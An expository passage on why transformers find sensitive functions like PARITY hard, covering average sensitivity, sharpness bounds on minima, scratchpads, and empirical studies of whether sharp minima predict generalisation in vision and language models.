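A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, so flipping any bit changes its parity. The task of computing parity, called PARITY, is therefore as sensitive to its input as a yes-or-no task can be. Recurrent networks learn it easily, but transformers struggle with it, and those that learn it on short strings usually fail on longer ones. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin attribute the difficulty to the sharp minimum that such a sensitive function requires on long strings.

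### Average sensitivity

Write the bits as $-1$ and $1$, and let $x^{(i)}$ be the string $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. The average sensitivity of a function $f$ on strings of $n$ bits is

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\;\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\big)^2 .$$

If $f$ only takes the values $-1$ and $1$, each bit flip that changes the answer contributes exactly 1, so $as_n(f)$ is the average number of such flips per input. Dividing it by $n$ gives the chance that flipping one random bit changes the answer, which is similar to the single-token measure that Vasudeva and colleagues applied to images.

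Hahn and Rofin compare PARITY with three other functions. MAJORITY reports whether more than half the bits are 1, so a flip matters only when the vote is almost tied. For odd $n = 2m + 1$, this means strings with $m$ or $m + 1$ ones, and in each of them $m + 1$ of the bits can tip the vote. That gives

$$as_n = \frac{2(m+1)}{2^n}\binom{n}{m} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}} .$$

FIRST outputs the first bit, so only one flip changes the output. MEAN outputs the average of the bits. Each flip changes that average by $2/n$, so the sensitivity is $\tfrac14 \cdot n \cdot (2/n)^2 = 1/n$.

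| Function | Average sensitivity | Value at 1,000 bits | Effect of randomly flipping 1% of 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | $n$ | 1,000 | answer changes 50% of the time |
| MAJORITY | about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ | 25 | answer changes about 6% of the time |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | answer changes 1% of the time |
| MEAN | $1/n$ | 0.001 | output moves by about 0.006 |

Even a network that computes PARITY perfectly does no better than chance once a few bits of a long string are wrong. No training method can make it robust to input noise without changing the function it computes.

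### Suitable weights exist

One-layer transformers fail at PARITY because no weights compute it. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$, whereas PARITY has average sensitivity $n$. Two layers are enough. Chiang and Cholak had already built a two-layer transformer for PARITY by hand, although they could not reach such a solution by training.

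PARITY is a simple combination of two majority votes, one nested inside the other. Hahn and Rofin use the fact that a string has an odd number of ones exactly when, for most of its ones, more than half of all the ones lie at or before that position. In a string with three ones, this holds for the second and third, which are a majority. With four ones, it holds for the third and fourth, which are only half. Transformers learn MAJORITY well, so the difficulty comes from the nesting, which turns two sensitivities of order $\sqrt{n}$ into one of order $n$.

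### Two ways to amplify a single bit

If a token attends equally to $n$ bits, flipping one bit moves the average by only $2/n$, so the rest of the network must amplify this change roughly $n$-fold to reverse the answer. A token can avoid this for one bit by attending to it alone, which is how a transformer can compute FIRST. But attention weights sum to one, so a token can't do this for every bit.

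The network can amplify the change through large weights in later layers or through layer normalisation, whose factor $1/\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}$ becomes very large when the variance $s^2$ of a token vector's entries is close to zero. Suppose the earlier layers have computed the parity $p = \pm 1$, but only at strength $1/n$, so that the token vector is $(p/n, -p/n)$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the normalisation factor is $n$ and the output is $(p, -p)$, which does not shrink as the input gets longer.

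Hahn and Rofin prove that a sensitive transformer needs at least one of these. For a string $x$, take 1 plus the largest normalisation factor in each layer, multiply these numbers over all layers, and call the product $B(x)$. Let $C$ be a constant that depends on the size of the weights, and $h$ the number of attention heads per layer. Then

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[B(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \ln n}} - \frac{h}{n} .$$

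For PARITY, the first term on the right is 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits, so if the weights stay the same size, the normalisation factors must grow with the length of the string. For MAJORITY, the right-hand side shrinks as $n$ grows, so the inequality does not require the factors to grow on average, although they must still be large for nearly tied strings.

Older bounds of this kind implied that even FIRST should be hard, although transformers learn it well. Hahn and Rofin avoid this by treating the first layer separately. They show that, for almost all strings, the combined influence of all $n$ bits on one token's first-layer attention weights is at most of order $\ln n$, however large the query and key weights are. The constant $C$ can therefore leave out the first layer's query and key weights, which a transformer needs to single out one bit.

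Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY without layer normalisation, but one entry of its positional encoding, the vector that marks each token's place, is the tenth power of the position. At the hundredth token, that entry is $10^{20}$.

### How a small weight change destroys the function

If we add 0.01 to the bias that feeds the first entry of the earlier vector $(p/n, -p/n)$, layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which leaves $p/n + 0.005$ in that entry. It then rescales the entry to its sign.

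| Length of the string | First entry if $p = 1$ | First entry if $p = -1$ | Outputs for the two parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.105 | −0.095 | 1 and −1 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1 and 1 |

At 10 bits the network still answers correctly. It starts to fail at 200 bits, and a smaller error in the bias would only raise that length. At 1,000 bits it gives the same answer for every string, so its average sensitivity is zero instead of the 1,000 that PARITY requires.

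In a real network each token vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, and the normalisation factor is large only when all of them are almost equal. A random change to the biases almost never preserves this, because the chance that the spread of $D$ entries stays below a small number $r$ shrinks roughly like $r^{D-1}$. After such a change, the normalisation factors are too small to support high sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin prove that a function with low average sensitivity must differ substantially from one with high average sensitivity, so a small change in the weights causes a large change in the function.

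### The sharpness bound

Let $S_{\rho,n}$ be the average squared change in the output, over all strings of $n$ bits, when the weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. For a network that fits the function exactly, this is the rise in squared loss, so it is a form of average-case sharpness. The positional encodings stay fixed. For a transformer with $K$ layers, width $D > 12K$ and outputs between $-1$ and $1$, Hahn and Rofin prove

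$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\;\liminf_{n \to \infty}\; S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty}\frac{as_n(f)}{2n} \;-\; K e^{-\Omega(D)} ,$$

where $\Omega(D)$ grows in proportion to the width. If the outputs are always $-1$ or $1$, the 2 in the denominator disappears. The condition on the width arises because the perturbed network's sensitivity per bit is at most of order $n^{6K/D - 1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor, which vanishes on long strings only if $D > 12K$. Language models meet the condition easily. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

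For PARITY the bound is 1, apart from the tiny last term. This is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make a trained network as inaccurate as that one. The parity of every second bit has an average sensitivity of $n/2$, which gives a bound of 0.5. For MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, $as_n/n$ tends to zero, so the theorem sets no minimum sharpness.

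Hahn and Rofin first let the strings grow and then shrink the weight change, so for any given weight change, however small, the damage appears once the strings are long enough. The theorem doesn't specify that length, and larger weights can increase it.

A positive $\varepsilon$ in layer normalisation also limits what the theorem covers. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* proves that, for fixed weights and $\varepsilon > 0$, flipping one bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by $n$. No such transformer can therefore compute PARITY with a fixed margin at every length, and the right-hand side of the sharpness bound is then never positive. Real transformers use a positive $\varepsilon$, commonly $10^{-5}$, which caps each normalisation factor at about 316. That still allows a lot of amplification on strings of a few dozen bits,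 but experiments are needed to determine whether networks at those lengths behave as the theorem describes.

### Sharpness against input length

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on each of the four functions, ten times at every length from 4 to 30 bits. They discarded runs that did not fit the function closely, and measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to the weights.

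| Function | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation between length and sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| MAJORITY | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| MEAN | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

The slopes rank in the same order as the average sensitivities. PARITY's slope is 28 times MAJORITY's, and its sharpness came close to 1, the limiting value in the theorem, at only about 30 bits. MAJORITY's sharpness also rose with length, which the theorem allows but does not require. Hahn and Rofin also tested longer strings, but not on PARITY, because training on it at those lengths was not feasible. To save compute, they used networks of width 4, well below the 24 that the theorem requires for two layers.

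They also checked the trade-off between weights and normalisation by varying the weight decay and the learning rate. Among networks trained on strings of the same length, those with smaller weights had larger normalisation factors. For PARITY, longer strings required larger weights or larger normalisation factors. For the other functions, the trade-off did not visibly depend on string length.

During training on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. It then declined, but after 100,000 steps it was still much higher than for the low-sensitivity functions. These results are averages over 39 successful runs.

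Hahn and Rofin argue that the theorem also explains why solutions for short strings fail on long ones, but they did not test this directly. Training only gets close to a minimum, and the two-entry example shows why that may not be enough. A bias that is wrong by 0.01 does no harm on strings shorter than 200 bits but makes the network fail on longer ones, so training on 25-bit strings would give no reason to correct it.

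### What transformers learn when the data leave a choice

To find out which functions transformers tend to learn, Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Each trained network's outputs on all 1,024 strings defined a new function. The new functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, especially when the network had trained on few strings. Hahn and Rofin then trained fresh transformers on all 1,024 strings, using either the original or the new functions as labels. The networks that fitted the less sensitive functions had flatter minima.

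This agrees with the idea that training prefers flat minima and that this preference leads to insensitive functions. It doesn't prove that idea, because Hahn and Rofin did not vary flatness independently of the function. The theorem describes the shape of the landscape, not the path training takes through it.

The experiment followed earlier work by Bhattamishra and colleagues. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compared transformers and LSTMs that fitted the same training data almost perfectly. The transformers had learned less sensitive functions. This bias helped on sparse parities, which depend on only a few bits of a long string. Transformers generalised well there and LSTMs struggled, the reverse of the usual result on full PARITY. Both kinds of network became more sensitive during training, on Boolean functions and in sentiment classification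 of real text.

The same geometry helps explain why transformers with random weights are insensitive. If nearly every small change to the weights destroys high sensitivity, highly sensitive transformers can fill only a tiny part of weight space. On long inputs, a transformer with random weights almost certainly has strings on which no single bit flip changes the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* reports that a random Boolean function has such a string only about 63% of the time, so the abundance of insensitive functions does not fully explain why random transformers are insensitive.

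### PARITY one step at a time

Transformers learn PARITY well if they can write intermediate results to a scratchpad. In the version Hahn and Rofin tested, the model outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. For the string 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 regardless of the string's length.

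The sharpness bound no longer applies when the model uses a scratchpad, and measured sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits, with no clear upward trend. The sharp minimum therefore comes from computing PARITY in one pass, not from the task itself. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the scratchpad model was an encoder-decoder of width 32, while the one-pass models were encoders of width 128.

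The scratchpad doesn't make the final answer robust to noise, because flipping one input bit still reverses the last entry, even if the network is at a flat minimum. High average sensitivity forces a sharp minimum only when the network computes the function in a single pass.

### The implication runs one way

For a wide transformer that answers in one pass, the theorem has the form "if the network is sensitive to most of a long input, its minimum is sharp". It follows that a transformer at a flat minimum must have low sensitivity on long inputs. Nothing follows from sharpness alone:

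| | Sensitive to most bits | Sensitive to few bits |
|---|---|---|
| Flat minimum | impossible on long strings | possible, as for MEAN |
| Sharp minimum | PARITY | possible, for example after rescaling |

The bottom right cell matters for vision transformers. Rescaling can sharpen a minimum without changing the function, as in the network with weights $(10, 0.1)$, and the same applies to a transformer that computes FIRST. Weight decay, the learning rate or uneven label noise can also produce unnecessary sharpness during training. A network at a sharp minimum can therefore still tolerate noisy inputs, which is compatible with Hahn and Rofin's theorem.

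The top row supports part of the old intuition about flat minima. For outputs of $-1$ and $1$, the bound caps the chance that flipping one random bit changes the answer. In the limit of long strings, this cap is roughly the sharpness, so a sharpness of 0.01 would allow a change in about 1% of cases. But flipping many bits at once can change the answer more often. For MAJORITY, the chance that a single flip changes the answer tends to zero as strings get longer, yet flipping 1% of the bits still changes it about 6% of the time.

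### Flat solutions for simple functions

Hahn and Rofin show that sensitive functions have no flat solutions, but they don't show that insensitive functions have them. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) construct flat solutions for weighted sums of $\omega$ parities, each over $k$ of the $n$ bits. In their hand-built transformer, the first attention layer averages the $k$ bits of each parity. A small network then looks up whether the number of ones is even or odd, and a second attention layer adds up the results.

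The trace of the loss Hessian for this transformer grows at most in proportion to $\omega k^3$, where $\omega$ is the number of parities and $k$ is the number of bits in each. The bound increases with $k$ because the average of $k$ bits moves in steps of $1/k$, and the lookup has to switch between "even" and "odd" at every step. More bits therefore require a steeper lookup function, which increases sensitivity to the weights.

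Lintilhac and Shaikh turn this into a guarantee for new data with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network whose weights carry random noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that noise and $m$ the number of training examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{test}}(w + \text{noise})\big] \le \sigma^2\big(O(\omega k^3) + P\big) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2m}\left(\frac{O(k^3 + \omega k \ln^2 n)}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)} .$$

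The first term measures sharpness, and $P$ accounts for how curvature changes away from the minimum. The second term depends on the size of the weights, and $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the test loss. More noise increases the first term and reduces the second, so the best $\sigma$ balances them.

The bound applies to a trained network only under the strong assumption that it fits the training data perfectly and that neither its sharpness nor its weight norm exceeds that of the hand-built transformer. Penalising sharpness and norm during training doesn't ensure that these conditions hold, because the optimiser can reduce one while increasing the other.

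To test the assumption, Lintilhac and Shaikh coded their construction by hand and compared it with trained transformers. They used 20-bit strings, 8,192 training examples and parities of one to five bits, with 11 random functions for each combination of $k$ and $\omega$. The trained networks had a Hessian trace and a weight norm about two orders of magnitude lower than the hand-coded ones, so the assumption about sharpness and norm held comfortably. But they were wider than the construction, and their training stopped at a loss of 0.02 instead of zero. When training on a function with five-bit parities did not converge, Lintilhac and Shaikh replaced the function with another. The test therefore leaves out the functions that the transformers failed to learn, where the assumption is most likely to fail.

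A gap of two orders of magnitude also means that the construction poorly describes what training finds and that the bound is loose. For ten parities of two bits each, the fully proven version becomes informative only at about 2 billion training examples, far more than the roughly one million distinct 20-bit strings. A second version replaces the proven limit on $P$ with a measured estimate and is informative at 8,192 examples, but it is not fully proven. The predicted trend did hold in the experiments, where the gap between training and test error grew at an increasing rate with $k$, particularly for large $\omega$.

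Lintilhac and Shaikh apply the same method to PARITY with a scratchpad. Their bound on the error grows in proportion to the length of the string if the model writes intermediate steps, and exponentially if it answers in one pass. Both are upper limits, so the exponential bound doesn't prove that the one-pass version must fail. Hahn and Rofin's theorem is better evidence that it must, because it shows that every one-pass solution is sharp.

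### From bit strings to photographs and sentences

Average sensitivity weights every possible string equally, but natural inputs are a tiny and unusual subset of those strings. A network could be very sensitive on meaningless strings and barely sensitive on real sentences, or the other way round. The theorems also concern flips of single bits, whereas noise in a photograph changes many pixel values slightly.

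Most image classification is probably much closer to MAJORITY than to PARITY, because a picture of a dog usually still shows a dog when one patch is noisy. In Vasudeva and colleagues' tests, noise in one patch changed a small vision transformer's prediction only 0.5% of the time. If the sharpness bound applied to images in the same form, it would require a sharpness of only 0.005 at that rate, on a scale where 1 means the network has lost the function entirely. So the bound can't explain why Chen and colleagues found vision transformers at sharp minima. The optimiser, weight decay and weight scale are more likely causes.

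Some language tasks are more sensitive, such as calculations that one wrong digit can spoil. When a task depends on most of a long input, the theory suggests that a transformer would need a sharp minimum to answer in one pass, but not if it used intermediate steps. However, Hahn and Rofin proved their results for encoders with a single output. They leave open whether the same limits apply to transformers in which each token attends only to earlier ones, the usual design of large language models. They expect transformers to generalise well to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity.

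## Testing sharpness as a predictor on several hundred trained models

Hahn and Rofin's theorem allows a network at a sharp minimum to tolerate noisy inputs, but it doesn't show how common such networks are. Sharpness would still be a useful warning sign if flatter networks usually did better on new or corrupted data. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in 2023 on several hundred trained networks, most of them transformers. Researchers have since developed new sharpness measures in response to their results, including some designed around the symmetries of attention.

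The study distinguished two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error, which would at least suggest a causal link. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest models generalise well, although some sharp models may too. Sharp networks with low test error, such as the rescaled ones that Dinh and colleagues constructed, are evidence against the strong hypothesis but not the weak one.

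To measure correlation, they computed Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and test error. Let $C$ be the number of pairs of models in which the sharper one has the higher test error, and $D$ the number in which it has the lower. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The sharper model has the higher test error in a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs. That share is 73% when $\tau$ is 0.46 and 16% when $\tau$ is $-0.68$. Small values of $\tau$ are weak evidence of a relationship, because with 50 models and no real relationship, $\tau$ would still fall between about $-0.19$ and $0.19$ in 95% of cases.

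### Earlier evidence from convolutional networks

The best-known evidence for sharpness as a predictor came from Keskar and colleagues, who found much sharper minima and worse test results after large-batch training. Batch size was the only training setting that differed within each comparison, and it could have caused both effects without any link between them. They also tried to improve large-batch training with methods such as data augmentation and adversarial training. In preliminary tests, these methods reduced the gap in test accuracy, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

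Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven training settings with three values each, which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ convolutional networks, and trained each on CIFAR-10 until its loss fell to about 0.01. They then compared how well more than 40 measures ranked the networks by *generalisation gap*, the test error minus the training error. Sharpness measures did best overall. The best one was based on how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. Its rank correlation with the gap was 0.48 across all the networks.

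To see where a measure works, they also computed the correlation within groups of networks that differ in a single setting. They did the same for common rules of thumb, such as "a higher learning rate generalises better":

| Setting that differs | Correlation for sharpness | Correlation for the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
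| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Sharpness correlates positively with the gap in every row, which no rule about a single setting could achieve. But anyone who knew how the networks had been trained could have ranked them slightly better with the seven rules than by measuring sharpness. The comparison slightly favors the rules, because they come from long experience with test results, while sharpness is computed from the training data alone.

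Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much sharpness helps predict which of two networks generalises better when up to two of the settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best sharpness measure scored 0.054 in the least favourable case. This was the highest score of any measure they studied, but most of the uncertainty remained.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) judged each measure by its worst case rather than its average error. A measure that ranks networks correctly in nine situations and always wrongly in a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but it has failed as a theory of generalisation. The researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and paired training set-ups that differed in one setting. Each of the 24 measures they tested, including sharpness measures, got the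 order wrong every time for at least one pair of set-ups.

One flatness measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. The effects of changing width were hard to predict, partly because they were usually small. Of 4,000 pairs of models that differed in width, only 328 had a difference in test error larger than the random variation between runs.

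The worst case is a strict standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that they studied different networks, without the dropout that most of Jiang's used. Flatness measures still did fairly well on average in both studies. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) continues the dispute.

### Vision transformers on ImageNet

None of these networks was a transformer, and all were small. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested larger models and compared only those with the same architecture and training images, which in one respect makes it easier to predict from sharpness. They mostly used adaptive sharpness, which removes the effect of rescaling the weights. In their main measure, each weight may change by up to a fraction $\rho$ of its own size (0.2% when $\rho = 0.002$), and a search finds the most harmful combination of changes.

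The first set has 56 ViT-B/16 models that Steiner and colleagues trained on ImageNet from random weights. They differ in augmentation, weight decay, dropout and the learning rate of a final tuning stage, and their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%. The second set has 54 models with the same range of settings, but they were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The third has 72 CLIP models, the original and 71 versions that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The table gives the correlation between sharpness and ImageNet test error, with its range across three perturbation sizes. Normalising the outputs stops a model from looking flat just because its outputs are large.

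| Adaptive sharpness | 56 ViTs, ImageNet only | 54 ViTs, ImageNet-21k first | 72 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, outputs normalised | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.08 to 0.04 |
| Worst case, not normalised | −0.42 to −0.34 | −0.13 to −0.10 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Average case, outputs normalised | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.03 |
| Average case, not normalised | −0.55 to 0.13 | −0.11 to −0.02 | 0.06 to 0.19 |

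For the same 56 models, the correlation ranges from $-0.55$ to $0.46$ depending on the definition of sharpness. A researcher who tried only one definition could have reported that flat minima help, hurt or make no difference.

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no setting supports either hypothesis, which is slightly too strong. Normalised average-case sharpness correlates moderately and positively with test error in the first column, and they note in their appendix that low sharpness does indicate low error in that case. It also correlates positively, at 0.29 to 0.43, with error on sketches, artistic renderings and other unusual images. However, the relationship turns weakly negative in the models with more pre-training, so it can't be relied on to predict error in a new set of models.

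The worst-case measure with normalised outputs divided the first set of models into two clusters, those trained with dropout (together with a related method that skips whole layers at random) and those trained without. But each cluster contained both good and bad models. Across the first two sets combined, models with more pre-training had clearly lower test error and clearly higher worst-case sharpness.

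### Fine-tuned models on unfamiliar data

If flat minima help anywhere, unfamiliar data would be a natural place to look, since a change in the data also shifts the loss surface and a flat minimum should suffer less from the shift. For the CLIP models, most of the evidence points the other way. These are the correlations between worst-case sharpness at $\rho = 0.002$ and test error:

| Test images | Outputs normalised | Not normalised |
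|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Artistic renderings (ImageNet-R) | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult (ImageNet-A) | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | −0.47 | −0.51 |

On all four kinds of unfamiliar image, the flatter CLIP models tended to make more mistakes. A few average-case sharpness measures had weak positive correlations with error, up to 0.26, but the negative correlations were more numerous and stronger.

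The language models provide a cleaner test because their training differed only in the random seed. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 50 of these models. The 50 models did about equally well on MNLI, but they differed widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. In one part of HANS, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

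Worst-case sharpness did not predict which models performed well. At the smallest perturbation size, its correlation with error on the three parts of HANS lay between $-0.24$ and $-0.07$. Average-case sharpness sometimes correlated more strongly with error, but the strongest correlation, $-0.58$, was also negative, meaning that flatter models tended to do worse. Training settings cannot explain this result because they were the same for every model.

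### Twelve definitions on CIFAR-10

The ImageNet results might have conflicted with earlier studies for three reasons. Transformers might behave differently from convolutional networks, large datasets might behave differently from small ones, or the models might have stopped too far from a minimum, where worst-case sharpness measures slope instead of curvature. To distinguish between these explanations, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small ViTs on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%.

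The networks differed in learning rate (over a hundredfold range), augmentation, mixup and use of SAM. The study applied 12 definitions of sharpness at four perturbation sizes each, which gives 48 correlations for each architecture on each of two test sets, CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | Sharpness | Correlation with error on CIFAR-10 | Correlation with error on CIFAR-10-C |
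|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| ResNet-18 | Adaptive, not normalised | −0.53 to 0.26 | −0.56 to 0.24 |
| ResNet-18 | Adaptive, outputs normalised | −0.52 to 0.30 | −0.62 to 0.18 |
| ViT | Standard | −0.61 to −0.04 | −0.63 to −0.14 |
| ViT | Adaptive, not normalised | −0.68 to −0.07 | −0.63 to 0.08 |
| ViT | Adaptive, outputs normalised | −0.44 to −0.11 | −0.52 to −0.11 |

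For the ViTs, all 48 correlations between sharpness and ordinary test error are negative, as are 47 of the 48 between sharpness and error on corrupted images. Sharper ViTs therefore clearly tended to do better, although Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the overall relationship for ViTs as close to zero. Where the correlation was $-0.68$, the sharper of two ViTs had the lower test error in 84% of pairs. The flattest ViT was not the best under any definition of sharpness, so the weak hypothesis fails here as well.

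The last column is the most relevant to noisy inputs. In this set, a sharp minimum did not predict that a ViT would handle corrupted images poorly. The figures combine all the corruptions, though, so they don't isolate pixel noise.

The ResNets explain part of the conflict with earlier work. Within any one combination of augmentation and mixup, sharper ResNets did have higher test error, often quite consistently. The relationship broke down only when the researchers pooled the combinations. A small example shows how this can happen:

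| | Sharpness | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks without augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Three networks with augmentation | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |

Within each row, the correlation is 1. Over all six networks, 6 pairs have the expected order and 9 have the reverse, so $\tau = -0.2$. Jiang trained his networks without augmentation because augmented networks often failed to reach the required training loss. His study therefore left out the variation that disrupted the relationship in Andriushchenko's.

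The ViTs showed no consistent correlation even within such groups, except among those trained with augmentation. So the architecture matters, but a small dataset and a low training error were not enough to restore the correlation.

The way sharpness was measured doesn't seem to explain the result. Using ten times as many search steps barely changed the values, and using smaller batches made little difference. Park and Kim had warned against measuring sharpness on clean images when training used augmented ones. For the ResNets, switching to augmented images had little effect at small perturbation sizes and made the correlation more negative at large ones, down to $-0.74$.

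### The learning rate as a common cause

Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that sharpness mainly reflects training settings, above all the learning rate. Training with a higher learning rate can only settle where the curvature is lower, so it tends to reach flatter minima. They found that adaptive sharpness also falls as the learning rate rises in both ResNets and ViTs, most clearly among models trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings.

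High learning rates tend to produce flatter models, so whether flatness goes with low test error depends on whether a high learning rate helps. It often does when a ResNet trains from scratch, and the flatter networks then have lower error. When a CLIP model is fine-tuned, a high learning rate moves the weights further from their pre-trained values and damages features learned from a much larger collection of images. The flatter models still do well on ImageNet but have higher error on sketches and renderings.

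This account also weakens the earlier positive evidence. Batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation, weight decay all affect the amount of gradient noise much as the learning rate does. Varying all of them in a study therefore mostly repeats one test of sharpness, though it may look like several independent tests.

The account doesn't cover the BERT models, which shared one learning rate, or the first set of ImageNet ViTs, where worst-case sharpness tracked dropout rather than the learning rate. It is also based on correlations, and Andriushchenko and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis for the CLIP models. A proper test would hold the learning rate fixed, change the sharpness by some other means and check whether the test error changes too.

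### A model where the right measure depends on the data

There might still be some better definition of sharpness that predicts test error everywhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue against this with a model simple enough to solve, the *diagonal linear network*. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by two weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and adds up the results, so it is a row of the two-weight networks $uvx$ from earlier. Its predictions depend only on the products $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. With a factor of one half added for convenience, the loss is

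$$L(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X\beta - y\|_2^2 ,$$

where each row of $X$ is a training example. Suppose the columns of $X$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. At a minimum, the Hessian then splits into one small block for each pair of weights,

$$\begin{pmatrix} v_i^2 & u_i v_i \\ u_i v_i & u_i^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $0$ and $u_i^2 + v_i^2$. Rescaling $u_i$ and $v_i$ in opposite directions changes these values but not the predictions. To remove that effect, scale the perturbation of $u_i$ by $\sqrt{|u_i|/|v_i|}$ and that of $v_i$ by the inverse. Both diagonal entries become $|\beta_i|$, the eigenvalues become $0$ and $2|\beta_i|$, and in units of $\rho^2$

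$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_i |\beta_i| , \qquad S_{\max} = \max_i |\beta_i| .$$

Average-case sharpness is low for *sparse* solutions, which use few inputs, while worst-case sharpness is low for solutions that rely evenly on all inputs. Average-case sharpness is therefore the better guide to test error when only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when all of them matter a little.

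Perpendicular columns are an idealisation, because they leave only one $\beta$ that fits the data. But the two measures can also disagree when several solutions fit. Take two training examples with four inputs each, $(1, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with target 3 and $(0, 0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ with target 0. Two of the solutions that fit them exactly, with $u_i = v_i$ throughout, are:

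| | $\beta = (3, 0, 0, 0)$ | $\beta = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case sharpness | 3 | 4 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 3 | 2.5 |

The sparse solution is flatter than the even one on average but sharper in the worst case. The training data don't determine which will predict better.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 diagonal networks on a task with 200 inputs, 90% of which were irrelevant. The rescaled average-case measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss and predicted it better than the version without rescaling. The rescaled worst-case measure could rank the networks in the opposite order. So sharpness can work as a predictor when the researcher knows what a good solution looks like and picks the definition to match, but nobody knows what a good solution looks like for a vision transformer on photographs.

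### Flattest solutions that fail

Most of the counterexamples so far are sharp networks that generalise well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) looked for networks that are as flat as possible but still fail on new data. Such networks would refute even the weak hypothesis.

The task uses strings of $d$ entries, each $-1$ or $1$, and the label is the product of the first two entries. Wen and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of rectifiers and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. For a network that fits all $n$ training examples exactly under squared loss,

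$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_w f(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

For a network with biases, let $x_i'$ be the input with an extra 1 appended. The first layer contributes $\|x_i'\|^2$ times the sum of the squared output weights of the active neurons to the squared gradient, and the second layer contributes the sum of the squared activations. Since $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$, the total is at least $2\|x_i'\|\,|f(x_i)|$, which equals $2\sqrt{d+1}$ for these strings. With $d = 30$, no network that fits the data can have a trace below about 22.3.

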